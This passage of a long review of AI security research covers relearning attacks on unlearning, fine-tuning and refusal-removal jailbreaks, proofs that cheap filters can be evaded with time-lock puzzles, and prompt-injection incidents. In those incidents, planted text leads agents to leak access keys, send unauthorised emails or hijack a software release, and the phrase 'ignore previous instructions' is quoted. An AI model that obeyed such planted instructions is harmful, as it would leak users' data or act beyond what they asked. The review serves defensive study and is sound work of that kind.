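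*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why unlearned knowledge returns so quickly. The numbers inside a model vary mostly along a few main directions. Existing methods change the model mainly along those directions, and further training easily reverses the changes. Xiao and colleagues target the minor directions instead and report much better resistance to relearning on three datasets. Other researchers still need to attack the method to test whether it erases knowledge or only hides it better.

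A very strong attack can also give a misleading result. Some attacks search directly over the numbers that represent the model's input instead of over words. The *SoK* survey reports that these attacks can't reliably show whether unlearning worked, because they come close to training the model. The answer may have come from the attack rather than from information left in the model.

The same problem of definition affects image generators. Developers may want to remove a model's ability to produce sexual images or imitate an artist's style. A model that no longer responds to the artist's name might still imitate the style from a description, and people can disagree about whether the result counts as imitation.

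Deleting a single record therefore has an agreed definition, and full retraining is a solution that anyone can understand and repeat. There is no agreed definition of removing a subject, so it is hard to say what a standard attack or a proof would have to show.

### Weights that anyone can change

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the defences around the model stop working, because anyone who downloads it can run it without filters or account monitoring. The developer also can't recall the copies to fix a mistake. An attacker can retrain the model too. Rando and colleagues call this attacker strictly more powerful than one who can only change the input, because the attacker can change both the input and the model. In research on image classifiers, such an attack would have been trivial, since anyone can train their own copy to give wrong labels. But someone attacking a language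 model wants dangerous knowledge and may not care if the model gets worse at everything else.

Some commercial models face a limited version of this threat because their developers let customers fine-tune them without seeing the weights. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) tested attacks through several of these fine-tuning services. OpenAI's service and Amazon's Bedrock screened for harmful fine-tuning, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

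Tamper-resistant training tries to ensure that harmful fine-tuning either makes little progress or ruins the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) shows that attackers can often get harmful answers without fine-tuning. One attack removes the internal signal that leads the model to refuse, and another writes the opening words of the answer so that the model continues from there. Both work because the safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in place. The paper proposes including the first attack in the model's safety training and reports that this makes both that attack and fine-tuning less successful.

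*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the data before training. The model never learns the material, so an attacker can't recover it and has to teach it from scratch. The filtered models appeared to withstand more adversarial fine-tuning than any earlier study had tried, though the researchers warn that the comparison is rough because studies use different models, data and settings. Filtering can't help with models already released, or stop an attacker who has the missing documents from giving them to the model. A filter that removes too much would also leave the model without useful knowledge of biology.

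Tamper resistance does poorly on the tests of maturity. Researchers haven't agreed on a limit for the attacker, though the amount of fine-tuning would be a sensible one. They also have trouble defining success. Nobody can stop a person from editing weights, so a defence has to prevent only the edits that teach the model something harmful while keeping it useful, and harm and usefulness are both hard to measure. Even a careful tester can miss a successful attack, because fine-tuning involves many more numbers and settings than changing an image does.

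*TamperBench* (2026) describes the result as "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". It provides a shared set of tools and uses them to run nine attacks on 21 models. This work could in time give the field a standard attack. It also notes that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so dangerous abilities that filters now block in a closed model may soon be available in a model that anyone can retrain.

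## Why do experts disagree about whether the problem can be solved?

Almost no one claims to have a complete defence against these attacks, but specialists who read the same results still disagree about the field's prospects, partly because they are answering different questions. Some ask whether a complete defence is possible, others whether real attackers will use the strongest attacks, and others whether defences are improving. The same person can be pessimistic about one question and optimistic about another.

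### Is a complete defence possible?

Experts in government and industry now openly doubt that prompt injection can be fully solved. David C thinks it may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns the agent in the company's web browser, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

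OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security. Fogel's warning is not a formal OWASP position. Like David C, Fogel blamed the design of language models. Fogel added that lists of approved commands have sometimes helped attackers, because the agent already had permission to run the commands the attackers needed.

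These are informed judgements, and several groups of researchers have tried to turn them into proofs. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered a filter that must block any answer containing malicious code. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way, so no filter can recognise all malicious code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and doesn't strictly apply to real ones. Antivirus software is also useful despite facing the same limit.

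Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. If a text is forbidden, an encrypted copy that the user can decrypt should be forbidden too. But any harmless sentence could stand for a harmful one under some code. A filter that sees only the answer and doesn't know the user's code must therefore forbid everything or allow everything.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. It also sets a very high standard, under which a sentence about the weather counts as dangerous if the user might have a code that gives it another meaning. The proof covers only filters that check the answer without the question. Anthropic's exchange filter checks both, so it might detect instructions to encode the answer. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a filter may not be able to determine what such instructions do without running them.

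Even a filter that judged every text perfectly could fail to stop someone from building ransomware. Ransomware consists of functions that ordinary programs also need, so a user who knows how they fit together can request each one in a separate conversation. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) studies this kind of attack and proposes a limit on how much a model's answers can reveal about a forbidden subject. Its method guarantees the limit by adding randomness to the responses, which makes them less useful. Glukhov and colleagues recommend controlling who has access to a model and monitoring what they do with it, as security teams do with other problems they can't eliminate.

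### A proof about cheap filters

Companies usually make their filters much smaller than the models they protect, to save time and money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that this gap can let harmful content past the filter. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computation.

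To make a puzzle, the sender picks two secret prime numbers and multiplies them to get *n*. The solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

*r* → *r*² → *r*⁴ → … → *r*^(2ᵗ) (mod *n*)

The last number is the key to the message. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't know the two primes has to do all the squarings in order, but the sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *n* is 77, and *r* is 2. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 77. The sender can skip the squarings because these remainders repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With very large primes and billions of squarings, the sender still finishes almost at once.

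An attacker can therefore hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. A filter could still block text that looks like a puzzle, so Ball and colleagues use the puzzle in place of the random choices that a program makes when it writes an ordinary prompt. The result reads like an innocent request, and a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish it from one.

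The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that there are many possible innocent prompts, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also relies on a model that Ball and colleagues construct, which recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and follows the hidden request. They show that filters fail against this model, but not that Claude or GPT-6 Astra behaves the same way.

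They argue that one such model is enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter needs it to work on every model. This argument is good for a regulator that can't inspect a company's model, but weaker for a developer that protects its own. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), accepts that the model may seem contrived, but answers that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Its example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that experts had considered theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

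Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far in concluding that there will always be a way past any filter. The proof doesn't cover filters that use about as much computation as the model, or filters with access to its internals. Anthropic's newest system is partly of the second kind, because its probe reads numbers the model has already computed. Ball and colleagues themselves conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals.

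A second proof covers filters that check a model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but only for harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain kinds of customers. The proof has little bearing on answers that an expert could recognise as dangerous, such as working instructions for a known weapon.

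In a small experiment, Ball and colleagues tested two freely available filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard missed 34% of them and ShieldGemma missed 79%. These are poor results, but a larger filter might do better.

### Proofs about prompt injection

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove David C's point about the design of language models. They first ask how well anyone could tell from the numbers inside a model whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

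½ × (1 − *d*)

Here *d* measures how different the two kinds of text look inside the model, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If *d* is 0.98, even the best method is wrong 1% of the time. The error is zero only if the two kinds of text never overlap. They certainly overlap at first, because a word has the same starting numbers wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues assume but don't prove that they also overlap at later stages, after the model has taken context into account.

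Pant and colleagues define a security requirement that if an outsider rewords a text without changing its meaning, the model's decisions about things like tool use must not change. They argue that no finite amount of training can guarantee this for the endless ways of rewording a text. That is plausible, but meeting the requirement isn't quite the same as resisting prompt injection. A model that obeyed every outsider's request, however it was worded, would meet the requirement and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. They also exclude designs in which separate software authorises the use of tools, so their result doesn't count against systems like CaMeL.

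*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) studies wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Suppose that a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes similar changes to similar prompts. Safe prompts can get closer and closer to the edge of the unsafe region. The wrapper changes none of them, so it can't change the prompt at the edge either, and at least one prompt that isn't safe gets through. *The Defense Trilemma* also gives conditions under which a whole region of unsafe prompts gets through. The proof doesn't apply to wrappers that alter some safe prompts or treat two similar prompts very differently. Many filters do the second, passing one prompt and refusing another that is nearly the same.

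*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes an informal argument that may matter more in practice. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The problem is that the agent can't tell whether this statement is true, not that the email contains an instruction. Attackers will invent such statements if the agent believes them, but an agent that ignores them will reject genuine approvals.

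In tests on an email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but attacks that adapted their false claims succeeded 96.7% of the time. Training a model against injections could even make it more vulnerable. In one test, the user asked only for a summary, but an email contained a claim that the assistant had permission to reply. Llama 3.3 sent a reply 54.0% of the time without SecAlign training and 88.2% of the time with it.

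This argument depends on the agent having no way to check a claim. A company could record approvals in a system that outsiders can't write to, and have the agent look there. That would work for refunds, but not for a client's claim that a delay will lose the company a contract.

Security guarantees are possible for agents that fix their plan before they read anything from outside. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares such an agent under attack with the same agent following its original plan, and counts it as secure if the attack causes no new leak. The paper proves or refutes the security of 25 example agents and shows, for instance, that a lock on an agent's tools must take effect before the agent first reads untrusted text. It does not cover agents whose model chooses every step, because they have no fixed plan to compare against.

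In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security specialists Schneier and Raghavan called prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" but also wrote that nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and outside text through one channel could be immune. The two statements are compatible if the first is about today's models, for which they consider general safeguards impossible. They suggest that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A restaurant could choose fast and secure, with an agent that only takes food orders and refers everything else to a manager.

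Experts disagree less about whether the problem can be solved than the headlines suggest. The proofs rule out perfect security for certain designs, but they don't establish how often a commercial model must fail. A company that needs an agent for one narrow task, or can accept an occasional failure, may have a workable solution even if all the proofs are correct.

### Do real attackers use the strongest attacks?

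In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that research had lost touch with practice. Researchers were publishing powerful mathematical attacks while real attackers fooled machine learning systems by simple means, so companies had given defences against the mathematical attacks a low priority. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known attacks that others had described as "real-world". It says that academics carried out some of them without malice, and that other attacks would not have given a real attacker what they wanted.

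In his 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Bruce Schneier also expected attackers to target the ordinary software around machine learning models once the science improved. He compared this with cryptography, where attackers usually attack the software around a cipher because it is weaker than the cipher. For example, researchers had built a plastic turtle that an image classifier labelled a gun, but an intruder who broke into the computer could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun". This is much easier and would work even on a classifier that resisted every adversarial example.

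The point about simple means is less reassuring for language models, because anyone can write an instruction in an email, while fooling an image classifier with invisible changes takes mathematics. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, people writing by hand beat every challenge. An attacker can now also have a language model run an elaborate search without understanding how the search works.

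Most of the attacks recorded in 2025 and 2026 were demonstrations. Security researchers discovered EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, and reported it to Microsoft. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), Schneier described an attack in which planted text made an AI system search a user's Google Drive for secret access keys and hide them in the address of an image. He concluded that no agent was secure against such attacks. In an internal test, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email that made the company's browser agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

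In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from the company Manifold Security, showed that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude's extension waited for a click before it started one of its built-in tasks, but it never checked that the click came from the user. In the headline, Constantin blames the same flaw for all four attacks, but this one exploited an ordinary programming mistake of the kind Schneier had predicted and did not require deceiving the model.

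An attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, reached real users in February 2026. A researcher had shown that an instruction in the title of a bug report could hijack the AI agent that sorted the project's reports. An unknown attacker then exploited this weakness to release an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed a separate, legitimate AI agent on developers' computers. Because that agent was legitimate, the damage was limited, but the attacker could have installed something more harmful. The case supports both sides of the dispute, since a simple sentence was enough to start the attack, but ordinary weaknesses in the project's release process made it serious.

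### Injections on the public web

Two large studies have looked for prompt injections that website owners and users have actually posted. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about 1.2 billion web addresses in an archive from October 2025. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Website owners had written about 81% of the injections.

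Many of the people who wrote these injections were defending their own sites. Across this archive and two smaller sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect such systems, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was a command to ignore the model's instructions and return random numbers. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages with injections, the models obeyed in at most 8% of trials. The highest rate was for smaller models reading plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

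Google searched several versions of the same archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and requests for AI systems to stay away. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and many looked like experiments. The number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

These studies suggest that most injections on public web pages are neither sophisticated nor very effective, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues. But both studies began by searching for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Such a search would miss many of the attacks that worked best in Nasr and colleagues' tests, because they looked like routine office notices. Neither study covers private email, where an attacker would look for a company's invoices. Both also count attempts rather than victims, so they can't show how much harm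 injections have done.

Strong attacks may become more common, even if they are rare today. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are starting to automate their work. David C fears that prompt injection could follow the course of SQL injection, with a wave of breaches after companies have added language models to most of their software without planning for such attacks.

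### Is the field making progress?

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) say that a decade of research on adversarial attacks brought "little measurable progress". They blame a habit of proposing defences that scored well on a chosen measure and then failed when other researchers tested them properly. They warn that work on language models might repeat this pattern, and Rando and colleagues gave the same warning that year.

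Optimists can cite later results, such as SecPO's resistance to injections and the much longer time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak a newer model. Sceptics can reply that Google DeepMind's swarm still broke its strongest target in about a third of scenarios, and that testers keep finding new attacks when they get more time or better tools.

Both sides can accept all these results because they have different attackers in mind. Suppose a new defence cuts the success rate of each attempt from 5% to 0.05%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker will need 2,000 on average instead of 20. That helps a lot against a stranger who has to send 2,000 emails to the same company without anyone noticing, but only a little against someone who can pay for access to the same model, practise in private and then send a single email that works. The value of a lower average success rate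 therefore depends partly on what real attackers do.

OpenAI is optimistic because it thinks a developer can practise attacks too, and with better information. Its automated attacker could read the browser agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The company expects repeated rounds of attack and training to make attacks steadily harder. But the method only protects against attacks that the automated attacker can find or that OpenAI sees elsewhere, and outsiders may think of others.

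Sceptics should change their minds if an outside team attacked each new generation of models with the best methods of the day, on the same tasks and with the same budget, and succeeded less often each time. The team would have to report how often it succeeded within many attempts, as well as its average success rate. The UK institute's comparison is a step in that direction, though it involved only two models.

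Optimists should worry if the kinds of attack that developers have already trained models to resist keep working after small changes, or if better attacking models make attacks easier faster than training makes them harder. Confirmed thefts would be stronger evidence than demonstrations. Email providers could help by publishing how many injections they find in private mail and how many succeed. If companies give agents access to most of their mail and the wave of breaches that David C fears does not come, Apruzzese and colleagues will have the stronger argument.

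Resolving doubts about the design of language models would take different evidence, such as a capable model that kept instructions and outside text in separate channels. Such a model would answer David C's main objection, and the proof by Pant and colleagues does not cover such designs. It would not help with the refund request, because the agent would still have to find out whether the head of department had approved the refund.

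## How long does a defence take to get from paper to product?

The wave of breaches that David C fears depends partly on how soon people can install defences. The delay can be measured with three dates: when researchers first published a defence, when the company behind it first put it into a product, and when companies not involved in the work could get it. Public announcements can be used to date five defences against prompt injection: the instruction hierarchy, Spotlighting, CaMeL, FIDES and Contextual Agent Security. The last of these draws up a policy for each task from trusted information and checks the agent's actions against it.

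| Defence | Published | First product from its developer | Available to outside companies | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | July 2024 | 3 |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | Prompt Shields, May 2025 (preview) | March 2024 as a recipe, May 2025 as a feature | 0 as a recipe, 14 as a feature |
| Contextual Agent Security | January 2025 | Google's agent platform, April 2026 or later | April 2026 or later | At least 15 |
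| CaMeL | March 2025 | Chrome, announced December 2025 (in part) | By August 2026 | 9 to the announcement, up to 17 for outside companies |
| FIDES | May 2025 | Microsoft Agent Framework, May 2026 (experimental) | May 2026 | 12 |

### Retraining and filters

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI published the instruction hierarchy in April 2024. Three months later the company released a small, cheap model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) describes as the first to apply the method. Any developer could pay to use it the same day. Although OpenAI had to retrain a model to apply the method, customers could adopt it just by changing the model's name in their software.

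Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers probably took about four months to go from paper to product. The paper appeared in January 2025, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with filters of this kind in May. Customers got a protected model, but they could not put the defence around a model of their own.

Microsoft sells a separate filter, which it introduced as a jailbreak detector in November 2023. Zarfati (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, announced in March 2024 that Microsoft had renamed it Prompt Shields and extended it to injections. This was a preview, which customers could try before the full release about five months later. Neowin's *Microsoft announces general availability of two new AI security features* reported the full release together with the release of a copyright filter. Shao (2024), in *GA release of Protected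 Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*, dates the copyright filter's release to 3 September 2024.

The retraining and filters in these cases shipped within months, as one might expect when customers have to change so little, but Spotlighting took longer to become a built-in feature. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) gives three versions: putting markers around outside text, putting markers all through it, or encoding it. Zarfati offered the first two to developers in the same month as the paper, and anyone could copy them into a prompt. Microsoft did not announce Spotlighting as part of Prompt Shields until its Build conference in May 2025, although customers can switch it on as easily as any other filter. The built-in feature may have been less urgent because developers could already use the technique for free.

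### Designs that change the agent

Designs that limit an agent from outside should take longer to reach the market if customers have to rebuild their agents. Narisetty and colleagues compared how much customers would have to change to use several of these designs. CaMeL requires them to rewrite the agent, FIDES requires a new planner, and Progent requires no change to the agent.

Having a defence's inventors inside the company may matter more than how easy the defence is to install. Google and Microsoft have announced products that draw on CaMeL and FIDES, which their own researchers invented. Progent, whose code comes from a group at Berkeley, appeared in April 2025, between CaMeL and FIDES. It is easier to install, so it should have reached products first if rebuilding were the main obstacle.

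Costa and colleagues published FIDES in May 2025, and Microsoft added it to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, a year later. Microsoft reduced the rebuilding by turning FIDES into a layer that a developer switches on with a few lines of configuration. The labels still take work. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The developer has to make four declarations:

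- Bug reports are untrusted.
- The project's files are private.
- The tool that posts comments may send out only public information.
- The tool that changes files must not run once the agent has read anything untrusted.

If a planted instruction then gets the agent to open a file of passwords, the software blocks the public comment that would reveal them.

A company's agent may use dozens of tools from several suppliers, and most suppliers don't provide labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that can add the labels. For each tool, somebody has to specify the format of its results, write a function that carries labels from the inputs to the results, and write or choose a policy. GitHub has done part of this work for its own tools. Its coding agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, can enforce rules on some of those tools, but only if the user turns on an experimental setting.

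The first release of FIDES trusted unlabelled data, but Microsoft's documentation now lists "untrusted" as the default for a tool's output. A company can run FIDES without enforcement at first, to see how often it would interrupt legitimate work. FIDES works only with agents written in Python, and the documentation still describes it as experimental.

CaMeL reached a product sooner, but in a much looser form. In December 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) announced a checker for the agent in Google's browser, "inspired partially" by CaMeL and by Willison's older two-model design. The main model reads web pages and proposes an action. The checker, a second model, receives only a short description of that action and approves or rejects it.

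The checker keeps the idea of shielding one model from outside text. It lacks the interpreter and labels on which CaMeL's guarantee depends, so an attack can still succeed if the second model misjudges an action. Google controls both the browser and the agent, so it could add the checker without asking users to rebuild anything. By August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) was presenting the checker to business customers as one of Chrome's protections.

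Contextual Agent Security seems to have changed in a similar way. UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google now uses the design in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google announced that platform in April 2026, so the delay was at least 15 months. Narisetty and colleagues class the research design as deterministic, meaning fixed code makes the final check. In the product, a company writes its rules in ordinary language, and Google Cloud says an engine denies any tool call that breaks a rule or departs from what the user wanted. Applying such rules presumably takes a language model, which can make mistakes.

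Of these three designs, only FIDES has reached outside companies with its fixed checks clearly intact. The delays depend more on who has to do the work than on whether a defence sits inside or outside the model. OpenAI could retrain one model and Google could change one browser for everybody, but each company that adopts FIDES has to label its own tools.

### Controls that switch things off

Some recent controls needed no new research, because they apply the old principle of least privilege. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that turns off live web access, agent mode, file downloads and several other features. OpenAI offered it to large organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

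In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still read saved copies of web pages, but it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. This blocks attacks that send private data out in a web address. A saved page can still contain a planted instruction that might distort ChatGPT's answer. Because some work depends on apps, administrators can allow particular apps and particular actions within them. Each exception gives an attacker another possible way to get data out.

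OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that it leaves available, such as internet access for its coding agent, Codex. It plans to remove the label from a feature once defences have improved enough for general use. Until then, the user has to decide whether the feature is worth the risk.

Chrome's limits are more selective. Suppose a user asks the agent to order the ingredients for a recipe. In Parker's design, the agent may read only sites that are relevant to the task, and may click or type only on some of those. An instruction hidden in the recipe can't send the agent to the user's webmail unless the checker wrongly classifies webmail as relevant. Google didn't yet know how often the limits would interfere with ordinary tasks, so it began with a simpler version that keeps a single list of sites where the agent may both read and act.

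Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a banking or medical site, which it recognises from a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password. The promise is weaker for purchases and messages, where Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

Companies that build their own agents can buy similar controls. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes a gateway that a company can route all its agents' traffic through, to stop them from contacting unapproved services. Some of the related access controls are still in preview. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes a Microsoft toolkit that enforces a company's policies while an agent runs and keeps a record for auditors.

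### On sale before the tests

A short delay can also mean that a company sold a defence before anybody had tested it properly. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, Willison (2024) doubted that the instruction hierarchy would give complete protection. Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that, within days of the release, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that the hierarchy made little difference to common injections. Rehberger advised developers not to depend on system instructions alone to protect data.

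Later measurements support his view. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o mini on two benchmarks, in which existing, non-adaptive attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete success. OpenAI has since built a set of training tasks in which a program can check whether the model obeyed the higher-ranking message. The three-month delay was therefore the time to a first attempt at a method that OpenAI is still improving.

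Spotlighting has a similar history. When Microsoft released it as a built-in feature, the company repeated the original research finding that Spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%. Five months after the Build conference, Nasr and colleagues reported that their adaptive search beat Spotlighting more than 95% of the time.

Neither figure necessarily applies to the feature Microsoft sells. Nasr and colleagues attacked the published method, which only marks outside text. Microsoft's sample output lists suspicious sentences with a risk level, so the feature also works as a detector. A buyer would need an adaptive test of the feature itself.

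*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, published by Google DeepMind in May 2025, already gave some reason for caution. It tested a version of Spotlighting that inserts a marker after every eight characters. This version worked mainly by breaking up the injection's words, which made the model less likely to recognise them as an instruction. The researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages. Google still uses "techniques like spotlighting" in Chrome, but as one layer among several, which is sensible for an easily applied defence with known weaknesses.

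Microsoft also released FIDES without a strong adaptive test by outsiders. Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in this class of defences rests mostly on tests against fixed sets of attacks, as confidence in filters once did. The risk is smaller for FIDES because its checks don't depend on recognising an attack and Microsoft calls it experimental.

Chen and colleagues at Berkeley tested SecPO against adaptive attacks before publishing it in October 2026, and they released the code, training data and finished model with the paper. A company that runs its own open model could try SecPO at once. But no large developer appears to have announced a product that uses it or its predecessor, SecAlign, so the time from paper to product is still unknown.

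### How long older defences took

With older technologies, much of the delay came after the defence was available. Java programmers have had prepared statements, a standard form of parameterised query that protects against SQL injection, since 1997. A hacker magazine published an early description of the attack in December 1998, yet by David C's account it peaked around 2010. Programmers had to rewrite every vulnerable query on every website, and old code stayed vulnerable until they did. Labelling an agent's tools for FIDES is the same kind of work.

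Differential privacy took longer to reach a product. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined it in 2006, and Google began using it in 2014 to collect statistics from Chrome users. Researchers had to adapt the method to neural networks before Google could use it to train the language model VaultGemma, which was released in 2025, 19 years after the definition.

Delays of 3 to 17 months look very short in comparison, but the figures measure different things. The SQL figure runs until attacks began to decline, and VaultGemma came with a proven guarantee. The dates for AI defences mark a first release, which in several cases was a preview, an experiment or only part of the original design.

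### Five cases from three companies

Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and all of them come from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Only one involves retraining a model, so its short delay might reflect how OpenAI works rather than how quickly companies in general can ship a retrained model.

The choice of cases also makes the delays look shorter, because the table includes only defences that became products. It omits Progent and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. By December 2026, 20 months had passed since Progent's publication, so if a large developer released it after that, its delay would be the longest in the table.

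The publication date is an imperfect starting point too. A company can work on a defence for a year before publishing, or hold back the paper until the product is nearly ready, and either would make the delay look shorter. A fairer estimate would include the defences that companies tried and abandoned, but they rarely publish those.

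## How far have ordinary companies adopted these defences?

The usual starting point for measuring adoption is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). For it, a group at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, before most companies had heard of generative models. People often repeat the figure in the paper's introduction, that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In the detailed results, however, 22 said they did not secure these systems, three said they did, and three government bodies didn't give a satisfactory answer.

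Ordinary companies were probably even less prepared than the 28 organisations Kumar and colleagues studied, which had already invested heavily in machine learning. Of the 28, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

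*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, and 17.3% said that somebody had got around one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five people (3.6%) described an attack on the machine learning itself, and two of them doubted that it was deliberate. In one of the clearer cases, workers who feared that automation would take their jobs stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

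Grosse and colleagues found that companies had more safeguards if they had already suffered an incident, expected one, or had used AI for longer. Company size made no significant difference. Many participants dismissed an attack because outsiders couldn't reach their data or model. A follow-up study, *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), suggests they were often right, since few companies gave outsiders much access. That argument doesn't work for an email assistant, because anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to the model.

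### Surveys since 2024

The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) drew a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent all UK businesses with some online presence, except sole traders. About 21% had adopted AI tools, and another 10% were adopting them or actively considering it. Within this combined group of 31%, the survey asked whether the business had security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI. The answers were:

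- 24% had them.
- 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months.
- 31% had no plans to.

About 7% of all UK businesses therefore had any security practice for AI at the end of 2025.

DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) found a higher figure. In telephone interviews in early 2024 with 239 businesses that were using AI, 40% said they had security practices specifically for AI, 47% said they did not and 13% were unsure. The two surveys' figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that adoption fell. The 2024 survey deliberately included extra medium and large businesses and covered only certain sectors, and its 40% figure excludes companies that were only considering AI.

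Large organisations report much more activity. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, made up of 40% that repeat the assessment periodically and 24% that do it once. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* reports that the sample was 804 people in 92 countries, including executives, public officials, academics and members of civil society groups. They are not a random sample of companies, and the Forum produced the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. But the Forum asked the same question in both years, so the rise is the best available evidence of recent change among organisations that already attend to security.

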